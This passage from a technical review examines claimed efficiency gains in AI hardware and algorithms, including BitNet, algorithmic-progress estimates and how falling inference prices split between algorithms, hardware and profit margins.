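The Microsoft team estimated from an energy table that BitNet cuts the arithmetic energy of matrix multiplication 71-fold on a 7-nanometre chip. The measured gains are much smaller. On a GPU, a 3-billion-parameter BitNet ran 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary 16-bit model of the same size. With bitnet.cpp, Microsoft's software for running these models on CPUs, energy use fell by 55% to 82%, or a factor of about 2 to 6. Much of this saving probably comes from using less memory rather than from avoiding multiplications,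 because a three-valued parameter needs only about a tenth as many bits as a 16-bit one. Current GPUs have no circuits for three-valued arithmetic, so the rest of the estimated gain would require a new chip.

Luo and Sun (2024), in *Addition Is All You Need*, keep ordinary parameters but approximate the multiplication. A floating-point number consists of a power of two and a fraction, so multiplying two of them means adding the powers and working out

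(1 + x)(1 + y) = 1 + x + y + xy

Luo and Sun replace the last term, xy, with a small constant, which leaves only additions. They estimate that this could cut the energy used by 95% for multiplications alone, or by 80% when the chip also has to add up the products. Horowitz's table gives similar figures. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.1, so replacing one with the other saves 97%. Adding each product to the total takes another 0.9 picojoules either way, so the energy for both steps falls from 4.6 to 1.0 picojoules, or by 78%.

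The energy saving depends on using 32-bit numbers as the baseline. In the same table, an ordinary 8-bit integer multiply-accumulate takes 0.3 picojoules, while the 32-bit version without multiplication takes 1.0. The method would therefore also have to work with numbers with fewer bits to beat the arithmetic that many inference chips already use. Luo and Sun calculated the saving but did not measure it on a machine.

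### When an old process hides an advantage

A prototype built on an old process can look worse than its design really is, because its transistors are older. Moving a digital design from a 28-nanometre process to a current one would probably multiply its operations per watt by about 2.5 to 6. A 28-nanometre prototype that matches a current GPU in operations per watt may therefore have a considerably better design.

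The analog chip's digital controller uses about 65% of the chip's energy, and digital circuits benefit from a newer process even if analog ones don't. If the controller's energy use fell to a fifth and the analog part used the same amount as before, the chip's total energy use would roughly halve. Its designers also expect less leakage, better-matched transistors and smaller memory cells at 22 nanometres.

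Stella Nera should gain as well, since its tables use ordinary logic cells, which shrink better than dense memory. But the 3.7-fold gain in the abstract looks high for a move from 14 to 3 nanometres, because the much longer move from 28 nanometres brings a gain of about 2.5 to 6 times. The 8.3-fold lead over a conventional design at 14 nanometres needs no such adjustment, since a newer process would help both designs. That lead would change only if one design gained more than the other.

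### What a fair claim must report

Most of the corrections above were possible only because the authors published enough detail. A reader can check a claim of high efficiency if the paper gives:

- The task, the accuracy and the energy per answer, all at the same setting of the chip. Energy per answer needs no agreement about what an operation is. For Stella Nera it is 23.7 microjoules per image in simulation.
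- What counts as an operation, and whether the total includes work that the method skips or replaces.
- The number of bits in the inputs, parameters and outputs, with the raw TOPS/W beside any figure normalised to one bit.
- The process, voltage and speed, with the unconverted result first and the conversion factor beside any estimate for another process.
- Which parts the authors built and measured, which they simulated and which they calculated from an energy table.
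- What the power figure covers, including external memory, communication between chips, conversion between analog and digital signals, and static power.
- A baseline that a competent engineer would use, which means a conventional network with similarly short numbers, well-tuned software and a stated batch size, on the same process if possible.
- For an estimate, a range and the source of its inputs. Oh and Lee also ask authors of spiking papers to state how they spread the network over the chip's cores and where the spike rates came from. In one of their tests, taking the rates from training software instead of simulating the chip's own behaviour raised the estimated energy by up to 80%.

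## How much less computation does a network now need for the same result?

Developers can also lower the cost of each answer without a new chip, by changing the network so that it needs less computation. For classifying photographs, the operations needed per image at a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year during the 2010s. There is no equally direct record for language models. Studies of their training give central estimates of about three- to sixfold reductions a year, with wide ranges. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) call the extent of algorithmic progress in inference "still an open question".

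### The fixed-performance method

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic gain by choosing a test score, finding the network that reached it with the fewest operations each year, and fitting a curve to the decline. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. To match it, a network's five best guesses had to include the right label for 79.1% of the pictures. They trained popular designs using published code and noted how many passes through the training data each one needed. Multiplying the passes by the images per pass and the operations per image gives the total number of operations.

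The 44-fold fall in training operations therefore comes from both fewer passes and fewer operations per image, but only the latter reduces the computation needed to run the network. The table compares four of the record-setting networks with AlexNet.

| Network | Passes through the training data | Operations per image | Total training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11× fewer | 2.6× more | 4.3× fewer |
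| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2× fewer | 1.35× fewer | 11× fewer |
| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 3.8× fewer | 5.5× fewer | 21× fewer |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22× fewer | 2.0× fewer | 44× fewer |

A network's reduction in training computation is a poor predictor of its reduction in inference computation. EfficientNet-b0 set the record with a 44-fold reduction in training computation relative to AlexNet, but it needs half as many operations per image to run. GoogLeNet took less computation to train than AlexNet but takes more than twice as much to run.

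Hernandez and Brown compared two pairs of networks for inference. In the first, a small version of ShuffleNet produced their 18-fold gain over AlexNet in five years. In the second, it took three and a half years for EfficientNet-b0 to match ResNet-50, a 2015 network more accurate than AlexNet, with a tenth of the operations per image. The operations needed halved about every 15 months in the first comparison and every 13 months in the second. Two pairs are thin evidence, and Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work a "shallow investigation".

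A network's design fixes its operations per image, which is one advantage of the inference counts. The training figure depends much more on how researchers run the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the training gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Smoothing the training schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

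### Later estimates for training

The choice of target score can matter even more. An old design can reach an easy target with a modest increase in computation, so the new design seems only a little better. But the old design might need an enormous amount of computation to reach a hard target, and then nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that Hernandez and Brown's method could give rates differing by around a factor of ten for this reason. Hernandez and Brown tried two accuracy levels and found similar halving times for training, 16 and 17 months, but two levels are too few to rule the problem out.

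Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to over a hundred image classifiers instead of choosing a single target. The formula predicts accuracy from the training computation, the number of training images and the year. From the effect of the year, they estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval includes the older estimate of 16 months, so their work doesn't rule that estimate out and mainly shows how uncertain the rate is.

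For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed for the same result halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold per year, citing a 2024 study.

A more recent estimate is higher and less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests and 179 models into a single capability score, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

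capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k is how much capability a model gains from extra computation and b rises as algorithms improve. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With their average k of 0.168, an old algorithm would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times, as much computation to keep up for one year. But k came from just three families of Llama models, and the families disagree. Llama 2 implies a gain of fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold.

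### Why the gain depends on scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation at every model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without particular improvements. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023.

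Most improvements were small, and their effects overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary, to Transformers, the design behind most current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the training budgets of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77-fold.

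The gap widens because error falls as a power of training computation, C, and the power is larger for Transformers. If the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, then

gain from the new design ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

which keeps growing with C whenever q is larger than p. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to Transformers and 3.7-fold to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Everything else they counted adds 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total when measured in doublings.

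This makes a single yearly rate hard to interpret. For a developer training with only 10^16 operations, the whole period's progress might amount to 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. The rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. If the training budgets of successive mixture-of-experts Transformers grow each year as they have in the past, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so the rate against that baseline is zero.

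The 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Researchers also know much less about how to scale up LSTMs than Transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues varied the difference between the two powers by 25% in either direction, and the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their work but did not have enough data to test it.

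### What the inference evidence adds

Desislavov and colleagues counted inference operations directly, for image classifiers from 2012 to 2021 and for language networks from 2017 onwards. EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, uses about 1.4 billion operations per image, almost exactly as many as AlexNet, but its first guess was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet. (AlexNet's 79.1% in the earlier comparison counted an image as correct if any of five guesses was right.) Over the same period, the most accurate networks came to use far more computation. The most accurate network in 2021 was right 90.2% of the time and used 1,040 billion operations per image, over 700 times as many as AlexNet.

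The language results follow a similar pattern. On GLUE, a set of nine sentence-understanding tasks, a network that sets a record needs a lot of computation, but networks that need much less match its score soon afterwards. Desislavov and colleagues then estimated energy by dividing each network's operations by the operations per joule of graphics chips sold at the time. The energy per image rose exponentially for each year's most accurate classifiers but stayed almost level for classifiers as a whole. Better chips and algorithms therefore roughly offset the energy needed for the extra accuracy of ordinary networks, but not of the most accurate ones.

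For newer language models, the number of parameters is a rough guide to operations per token. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match each of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They divided this estimate by the model's actual parameter count to get its "capability density". The highest density doubled every 3.3 months, so the parameters needed for a given score halved in that time. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model matched a 7-billion-parameter one released about four months earlier. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months for 51 models released up to April 2025.

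| Study | Fixed result | What falls | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Training operations | 16 | 1.7 |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Operations per image | 15 | 1.8 |
| Hernandez and Brown | ResNet-50's accuracy | Operations per image | 13 | 1.9 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training operations | 9 (4 to 25) | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
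| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Skill at predicting text | Training operations | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | Training operations | About 5 | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Xiao and colleagues, with update | Average of five tests | Parameters | 3.3 to 3.5 | 11 to 12 |

The last row probably overstates the algorithmic gain, though it looks like the best evidence on language-model inference. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, regardless of how much text the tested model was trained on. A small model that scores well because it was trained on many trillions of tokens therefore counts as denser, even if its design is no better.

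The gain also depends on what the test measures. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year a little-known institution opened. A model has to store such facts because it can't work them out by reasoning, and earlier studies estimate that a parameter holds about two to four bits of factual knowledge. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no significant improvement over time for a given number of parameters. Users can therefore expect a much smaller model to match a given level of reasoning each year, but not to answer as many obscure questions unless it can look up the facts.

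### Ways to cut the operations per answer

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model needs fewer operations per token, but someone first has to train and run the large model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the computation used in the final training run doesn't include this extra work. Distillation also may not preserve performance. Xiao and colleagues found that models shrunk by distillation, or by pruning away parameters, usually had a lower density than the originals.

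A developer can also train a small model for longer. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, while inference takes about 2. Suppose a 20-billion-parameter model trains on 400 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model can match it by training on four times as much text:

| | 20 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 400 billion | 1,600 billion |
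| Training operations | 4.8×10^22 | 9.6×10^22 |
| Operations per token of output | 4×10^10 | 2×10^10 |

The smaller model's inference savings offset its extra training computation after 2.4 trillion tokens of output, or 4.8 billion answers of 500 tokens. A service giving 50 million answers a day would reach that total in just over three months. From then on the developer saves computation overall. A chart of inference operations would show a twofold gain, even though the developer has found no better algorithm.

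One way to correct for this uses a rule that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson take from earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson. They assume that doubling the training computation and halving the inference computation leaves performance unchanged. If so, the quantity to track at fixed performance is

training operations × operations per answer

The product is the same for both models in the example, so the algorithmic gain is zero. The rule is a hypothesis and surely fails at the extremes, since no amount of training would let a tiny model do everything a huge one can. But every trade of more training computation for less inference computation will count as progress in an inference trend that excludes training.

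Mixture-of-experts models also need fewer operations per token, but the saving is smaller than the number of active parameters suggests, because the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory. Li found that a model's total parameters predicted its factual knowledge better than its active parameters did, so a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters may store much more factual knowledge than an ordinary model that needs the same number of operations.

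Better training data can raise a network's score without changing the number of operations it needs for inference. Training EfficientNet-B1 with extra images raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5% at the same 1.4 billion operations per image. For language models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web-text datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency.

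### Savings that an operation count misses

Operations account for only part of the resources needed to produce an answer, and some of the most useful inference methods don't reduce the number of operations. Batching, for example, only reduces how often the parameters have to be read.

Caching avoids operations because the model stores its intermediate results for earlier text instead of recalculating them for every new token. But the usual rule of two operations per active parameter already assumes a cache, so estimates based on it don't count caching as a saving. FlashAttention, which rearranges how a chip compares tokens with one another, saves time and energy without changing the operation count, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note.

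Speculative decoding can produce answers faster even though it uses more operations per token. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model drafts four tokens for a 20-billion-parameter one, and each round produces three usable tokens on average. The large model processes five positions per round, and the two models together perform about 69 billion operations per usable token, over 70% more than the 40 billion needed without the draft model. But the chip reads only 8 billion parameters per usable token instead of 20 billion. With one user, when reading parameters is the bottleneck, answers could arrive more than twice as fast. The method could slow the service down with a large batch, because arithmetic is then the bottleneck.

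Even for ordinary networks, cutting operations doesn't increase speed by the same factor. *ShuffleNet* (2017) reports that a version of its network with 18 times fewer operations than AlexNet ran about 13 times as fast on a mobile processor. The follow-up, *ShuffleNet V2* (2018), shows that networks with similar operation counts can run at different speeds.

### Cheaper tokens and longer answers

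An image classifier processes each picture once, so operations per image and operations per answer are the same. A language model, however, can write any number of tokens before it answers. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, which improves their results on hard problems but takes many more operations.

Suppose a 20-billion-parameter model answers a question in 500 tokens, using 2×10^13 operations. A newer model with 5 billion parameters gives an equally good answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It uses a quarter as many operations per token but 20 times as many tokens, so it needs 10^14 operations, five times as many as the older model. If the price per token had also fallen fourfold, the answer would still cost five times as much. A study that tracks parameters or the price per token would record a fourfold gain.

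Reasoning models use more computation at inference to reach a result that would otherwise take more training, while training a small model for longer does the reverse. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, but required substantially more computation at inference. If answers also became ten times as long, the rule that multiplies training and inference computation would show no net gain. The fixed-performance method therefore has to count every token a language model writes, including its reasoning.

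### Does faster matrix multiplication help?

Most of a network's operations are part of matrix multiplications, so a faster way to multiply matrices would be an algorithmic gain for every existing network. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a preprint that gives the exponent of matrix multiplication as exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a computer has checked part of the proof. There is no sign of a practical effect on inference so far, and a large one seems unlikely.

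The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. The method taught in school multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) explains that the number of multiplications alone determines the exponent. An exponent of 9/4 means that the work of the best possible method grows roughly as n^2.25.

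But the exponent leaves out a constant, c, so the actual number of operations is closer to c × n^2.25. For n = 8,192, a realistic size for a layer of a large language model, the school method takes about 1.1 trillion operations, and n^2.25 is about 640 million. The new method would take fewer operations at that size only if c were below about 1,700. Methods with record-low exponents have generally had constants far too large to save operations on any matrix that fits in a computer. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete version of the algorithm, which should make its constant easier to study.

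Inference is also a poor fit for such methods. When a model writes text for a small batch of users, it multiplies a large square matrix of parameters by a narrow one with one column per user. The chip spends most of its time reading the parameters, and a method with fewer multiplications still has to read them all. Reading a long prompt involves wider matrices and more arithmetic, so a practical fast method could help there. It would have to work in low-precision number formats, though, and fast methods add and subtract blocks before multiplying them, which can increase rounding errors. Strassen's much simpler method has the same drawback, and a single round of it saves at most an eighth of the multiplications while requiring 14 extra block additions and subtractions.

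## How are falling inference prices split between algorithms, hardware and profit margins?

AI companies publish their prices but rarely say how many operations their models perform. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025, revised March 2026) uses those prices to estimate algorithmic progress in inference. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall in prices to algorithms, out of the five- to tenfold total described earlier. Adjusting for hardware prices in other reasonable ways gives estimates between 2.3-fold and 3.5-fold. The choice of models affects the estimate far more, and with one choice the algorithmic gain disappears.

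### From price lists to a yearly rate

Gundlach and colleagues took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they used the lowest price any seller charged. Epoch AI supplied the number of tokens each model used and the models' scores on three tests. The tests were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software).

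Multiplying the tokens by their price gives the cost of running a test once. This includes the tokens a model spends on reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues then fitted this formula to each test:

ln(cost of running the test) = a + b × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + c × t

Here s is the share of questions the model got right and t is the date in years. The middle term accounts for the higher price of higher-scoring models. It uses s ÷ (1 − s) because the last few percentage points before 100% are much harder to gain than the same number in the middle of the range. The main result is c, the yearly change in price for models with the same score. If c is −1.53, the price falls by a factor of e^1.53, or 4.6, each year.

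The main sample excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer comparing models on score and price would ignore it. Economists call the remaining models the Pareto frontier.

To separate efficiency from profit, Gundlach and colleagues ran the same regression on open-weight models alone. Any company may host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The team then removed an estimate of hardware progress from the open-weight trend and called the rest algorithmic progress.

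| Test | Models on the frontier | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | After the hardware adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2 to 9.6 | 3.2× |
| AIME | All | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9 | 8.2× |
| AIME | Open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9 to 11.3 | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32.2 | 3.3× |

The threefold estimate comes from the two open-weight rows. They agree closely, but their agreement is weaker support than two independent tests would give, because the tests share many models and use the same token prices. The SWE-bench result uses 13 prices, and its interval includes a price increase.

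The intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats the 138 prices for GPQA Diamond as independent when they come from only 93 models. Gundlach and colleagues added a new data point whenever a seller changed a model's price. They also dropped price increases, which they say usually happen when cheap sellers stop offering an old model. That is a sensible reason, but leaving out increases while keeping cuts makes the decline look steeper.

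"Algorithmic" is also a broad term here. It covers better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and the savings from training a small model for longer. The threefold rate therefore doesn't measure how fast operations per answer are falling.

Gundlach and colleagues say their rate is similar to the 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency, with hardware held fixed, reported in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025). But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it works out to about 1.8-fold a year, well below their rate of about threefold.

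### How much is profit?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of shrinking margins by dividing the price decline for closed models by the decline for open models. Their tables give rates for open models and for all models, but not for closed models alone, so the split below uses the rate for all models in place of the closed-model rate.

| Test | Total | Algorithms | Hardware | Remainder, attributed to margins |
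|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 3.2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× | 2.5× |

Measured in halvings of the price, the remainder makes up 9% of the decline on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME. Margins can't easily explain this difference, because a company charges the same price per token for science questions and mathematics problems, so its margin can't have shrunk much faster on one than on the other. The remainder must also include sampling error and technical differences. For example, closed models may have learned to solve mathematics problems with fewer tokens. Ranking algorithms first seems fairly safe on these figures, but the estimated size of the margin effect is little better than a guess.

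There is some direct evidence that margins fell. Among models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, the lowest overall price dropped suddenly but the lowest open-weight price did not, which suggests that competition forced closed sellers to cut their prices. Epoch AI considered shrinking margins as a possible cause in its own price study, described below, but found no clear evidence for them.

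The method also assumes that margins on open models stayed the same. A constant margin doesn't affect the estimate, because it raises the first and last prices by the same factor. But if the cheapest sellers' margin fell from 50% to 20% over the 19 months of data, that alone would have cut prices 1.6-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, and the algorithmic factor would be 2.4 instead of 3.2.

In an earlier version of the work, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained that sellers charge more for faster responses and that a model's own developer often charges more than other hosts. Taking the lowest price should reduce both problems. When a reader questioned whether even that price equals the cost of serving one more user, they agreed that many sellers probably still set prices with fast responses in mind. But scarcity could let sellers keep prices up while their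 costs fall. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

### Why did Epoch AI find declines of up to 900-fold?

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI reported that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For each of six tests, its researchers chose a score, listed the models that reached it, kept those that set a new low price per token, and fitted a line to those prices. They left out reasoning models because these generate many more tokens, which makes price per token misleading.

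The 900-fold rate appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Four models make up that series:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 60-fold in seven months, and Phi 4 alone accounts for most of that drop. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a drop of roughly 900-fold, though nobody observed a price falling that far.

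The estimated rate of decline also depends on the starting price. Epoch AI began each series with a model that had just set a record score, and such models tend to be expensive. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 64.8% in November 2022 at $20 per million tokens, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68.0% three months later at $2. Although the scores are nearly the same, the fitted price decline is about 16-fold a year if the series starts with GPT-3.5 and 9-fold if it starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

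Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower rates. The first is that they count the tokens each model uses, and newer models use more. This probably explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI checked six of its trends and found that the cost of running a test had fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the trend with the largest difference, the cost of running the test fell 200-fold a year, while the price per token fell 400-fold. But the check provides little evidence about reasoning models, which Gundlach and colleagues include.

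Their second reason is that Epoch AI's data start earlier, when a young market may have been changing unusually fast. But when Epoch AI removed the data from before January 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, which suggests the opposite. The explanation could still work if prices fell fastest during 2024 and more slowly in 2025, but then the unusual period would be 2024, not the start of the data.

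The third reason, a much larger sample, is the most convincing, because a single cheap model can greatly shift a trend line fitted to only four prices. Epoch AI's trends have between four and nine prices each, while the main regressions on GPQA Diamond and AIME use 53 and 42.

In both studies, prices fall faster at higher scores. When Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond into score ranges, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and 1.7-fold in the lowest, a difference that a single yearly rate obscures. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped stronger models more. Competition is another likely cause. A high score is expensive when only one company can reach it and becomes much cheaper once others catch up, and models with low scores had already been through that stage before the data begin.

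More recent figures are both below and above the five- to tenfold range. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. But these rates are for a class of product rather than a fixed level of capability, and today's economy models can do much more than those of 2023. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, says the price of achieving the same score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or nearly 13-fold a year.

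### Does the threefold estimate depend on the hardware deflator?

On GPQA Diamond, open-weight prices fell 4.60-fold a year before adjusting for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied this figure by 0.7 to remove the effect of hardware progress, assuming hardware costs fell 30% a year. They took the 30% figure from *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year* (2024), in which Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-chip server by eight and adjusted for inflation.

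When performance per dollar rises by 30%, the same computation costs 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of what it did before, so its cost falls by 23% rather than 30%. The adjustment should therefore divide by 1.3, which gives 3.54. Multiplying by 0.7 implies that performance per dollar rises by 43% a year.

The mistake happens to bring the deflator closer to newer data. Epoch AI has since calculated that the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in each quarter grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026), updated on 5 November, still gave that rate. But performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

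The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they mostly cover the fast period. Epoch AI's quarterly table, which matches these dates more closely, shows that the spending-weighted performance per dollar of newly bought chips rose 2.4-fold between the second quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, or 1.79-fold a year.

Of the algorithmic factors in the next table, only 3.22 is a published result. The others are recalculations, each equal to 4.60 divided by the deflator beside it.

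| Source of the deflator | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Algorithmic factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch prices of leading chips | 1.30 | 3.54 |
| *The Price of Progress* (multiplying by 0.7) | 1.43 | 3.22 |
| All chips bought since 2023, mid-2024 to end of 2025 | 1.45 | 3.17 |
| Chips bought each quarter, trend for 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 | 3.09 |
| Chips bought each quarter, mid-2024 to end of 2025 | 1.79 | 2.57 |
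| Rough yearly gain after mid-2024 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

All of these lie well inside the published 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Hardware progress explains a meaningful part of the price decline, but not all of it. Even with a deflator of 2, algorithms contribute slightly more than hardware.

### Why no deflator is exactly right

Sellers run their models on a mix of new and older chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so around 70% of it is less than a year old at any time. The lag between new chips and the chips in service matters because the Blackwell generation brought a sudden jump while older chips were still in use. With steady improvement, the chips in service would improve at the same rate as new ones, a few months later. The 1.45 in the table roughly corrects for the lag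 by using the average for all chips bought since the start of 2023. It ignores retirements, chips bought before 2023 and the time between a sale and first use.

It's also unclear whether the average applies to the cheapest seller, whose price determines the trend. That seller might have the newest chips, or old ones it has already paid off.

Epoch AI's newer figures cover only the chip or module, but companies selling inference also pay for servers, buildings and electricity. A company that rents chips pays an hourly rate, which can rise when chips are scarce even if the purchase price stays the same. The figures also include chipmakers' profits. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, which counts as a 15% improvement in hardware although the chip is the same. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners,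 which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

Both versions of the deflator use peak speed, which can miss much of the hardware gain. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents per unit of 8-bit computing speed recently rose by almost 80% in a year. If the same had happened in 2024 and 2025, the deflator of 1.49 would rise to about 2.6, and the algorithmic factor would fall to about 1.7. Long agent sessions put more strain on memory than exam questions do, so the correction for these tests is probably smaller.

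The algorithmic share also includes gains from better serving software. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes programs such as vLLM and TensorRT-LLM as steadily raising the output of chips already installed.

Epoch AI's newer measure counts bit-operations, so any money sellers saved by switching to numbers with fewer bits counts as algorithmic too. Gundlach and colleagues intend to include such savings, so this deflator fits their definition better than one based on raw 8-bit speed.

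Comparing old and new models at prices from the same date avoids most of these problems, because every seller can use current chips. The LessWrong version did this, mainly with prices from May 2025. Regressions on open models gave a decline of three- to fourfold a year, while tracking the cheapest model in each score range gave about twelvefold. The lower figures support the later estimate without needing a hardware deflator. But cheap hosts tend to drop old models, and the remaining hosts can charge more, so same-day prices may make old models look less efficient than they are.

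### Which models should count?

Adding the open-weight models that are not on the Pareto frontier changes the result much more than any deflator does.

| Open-weight models | Before the hardware adjustment | After it | 90% interval after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier only | 4.60× | 3.22× | 1.54 to 6.75 |
| GPQA Diamond, all | 1.21× | 0.85× | 0.43 to 1.70 |
| AIME, frontier only | 4.68× | 3.28× | 1.36 to 7.89 |
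| AIME, all | 2.66× | 1.86× | 0.96 to 3.61 |

A factor below 1 means that, after the hardware adjustment, achieving the same score became more expensive. With all 72 open-weight prices for GPQA Diamond, the central estimate is 0.85 and the interval includes 1, so the data show no clear algorithmic progress. Dividing by 1.3 instead of multiplying by 0.7 raises the estimate to 0.93, which doesn't change that conclusion.

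Gundlach and colleagues say that the declines are smaller "by almost a factor of 2" in the full sample. That is about right for AIME, but on GPQA Diamond the open-weight decline is nearly four times smaller. They attribute the smaller declines to developers building models for many purposes. A model designed for fast responses or for writing code may be poor value on science questions, so they don't conclude that models in general are improving less.

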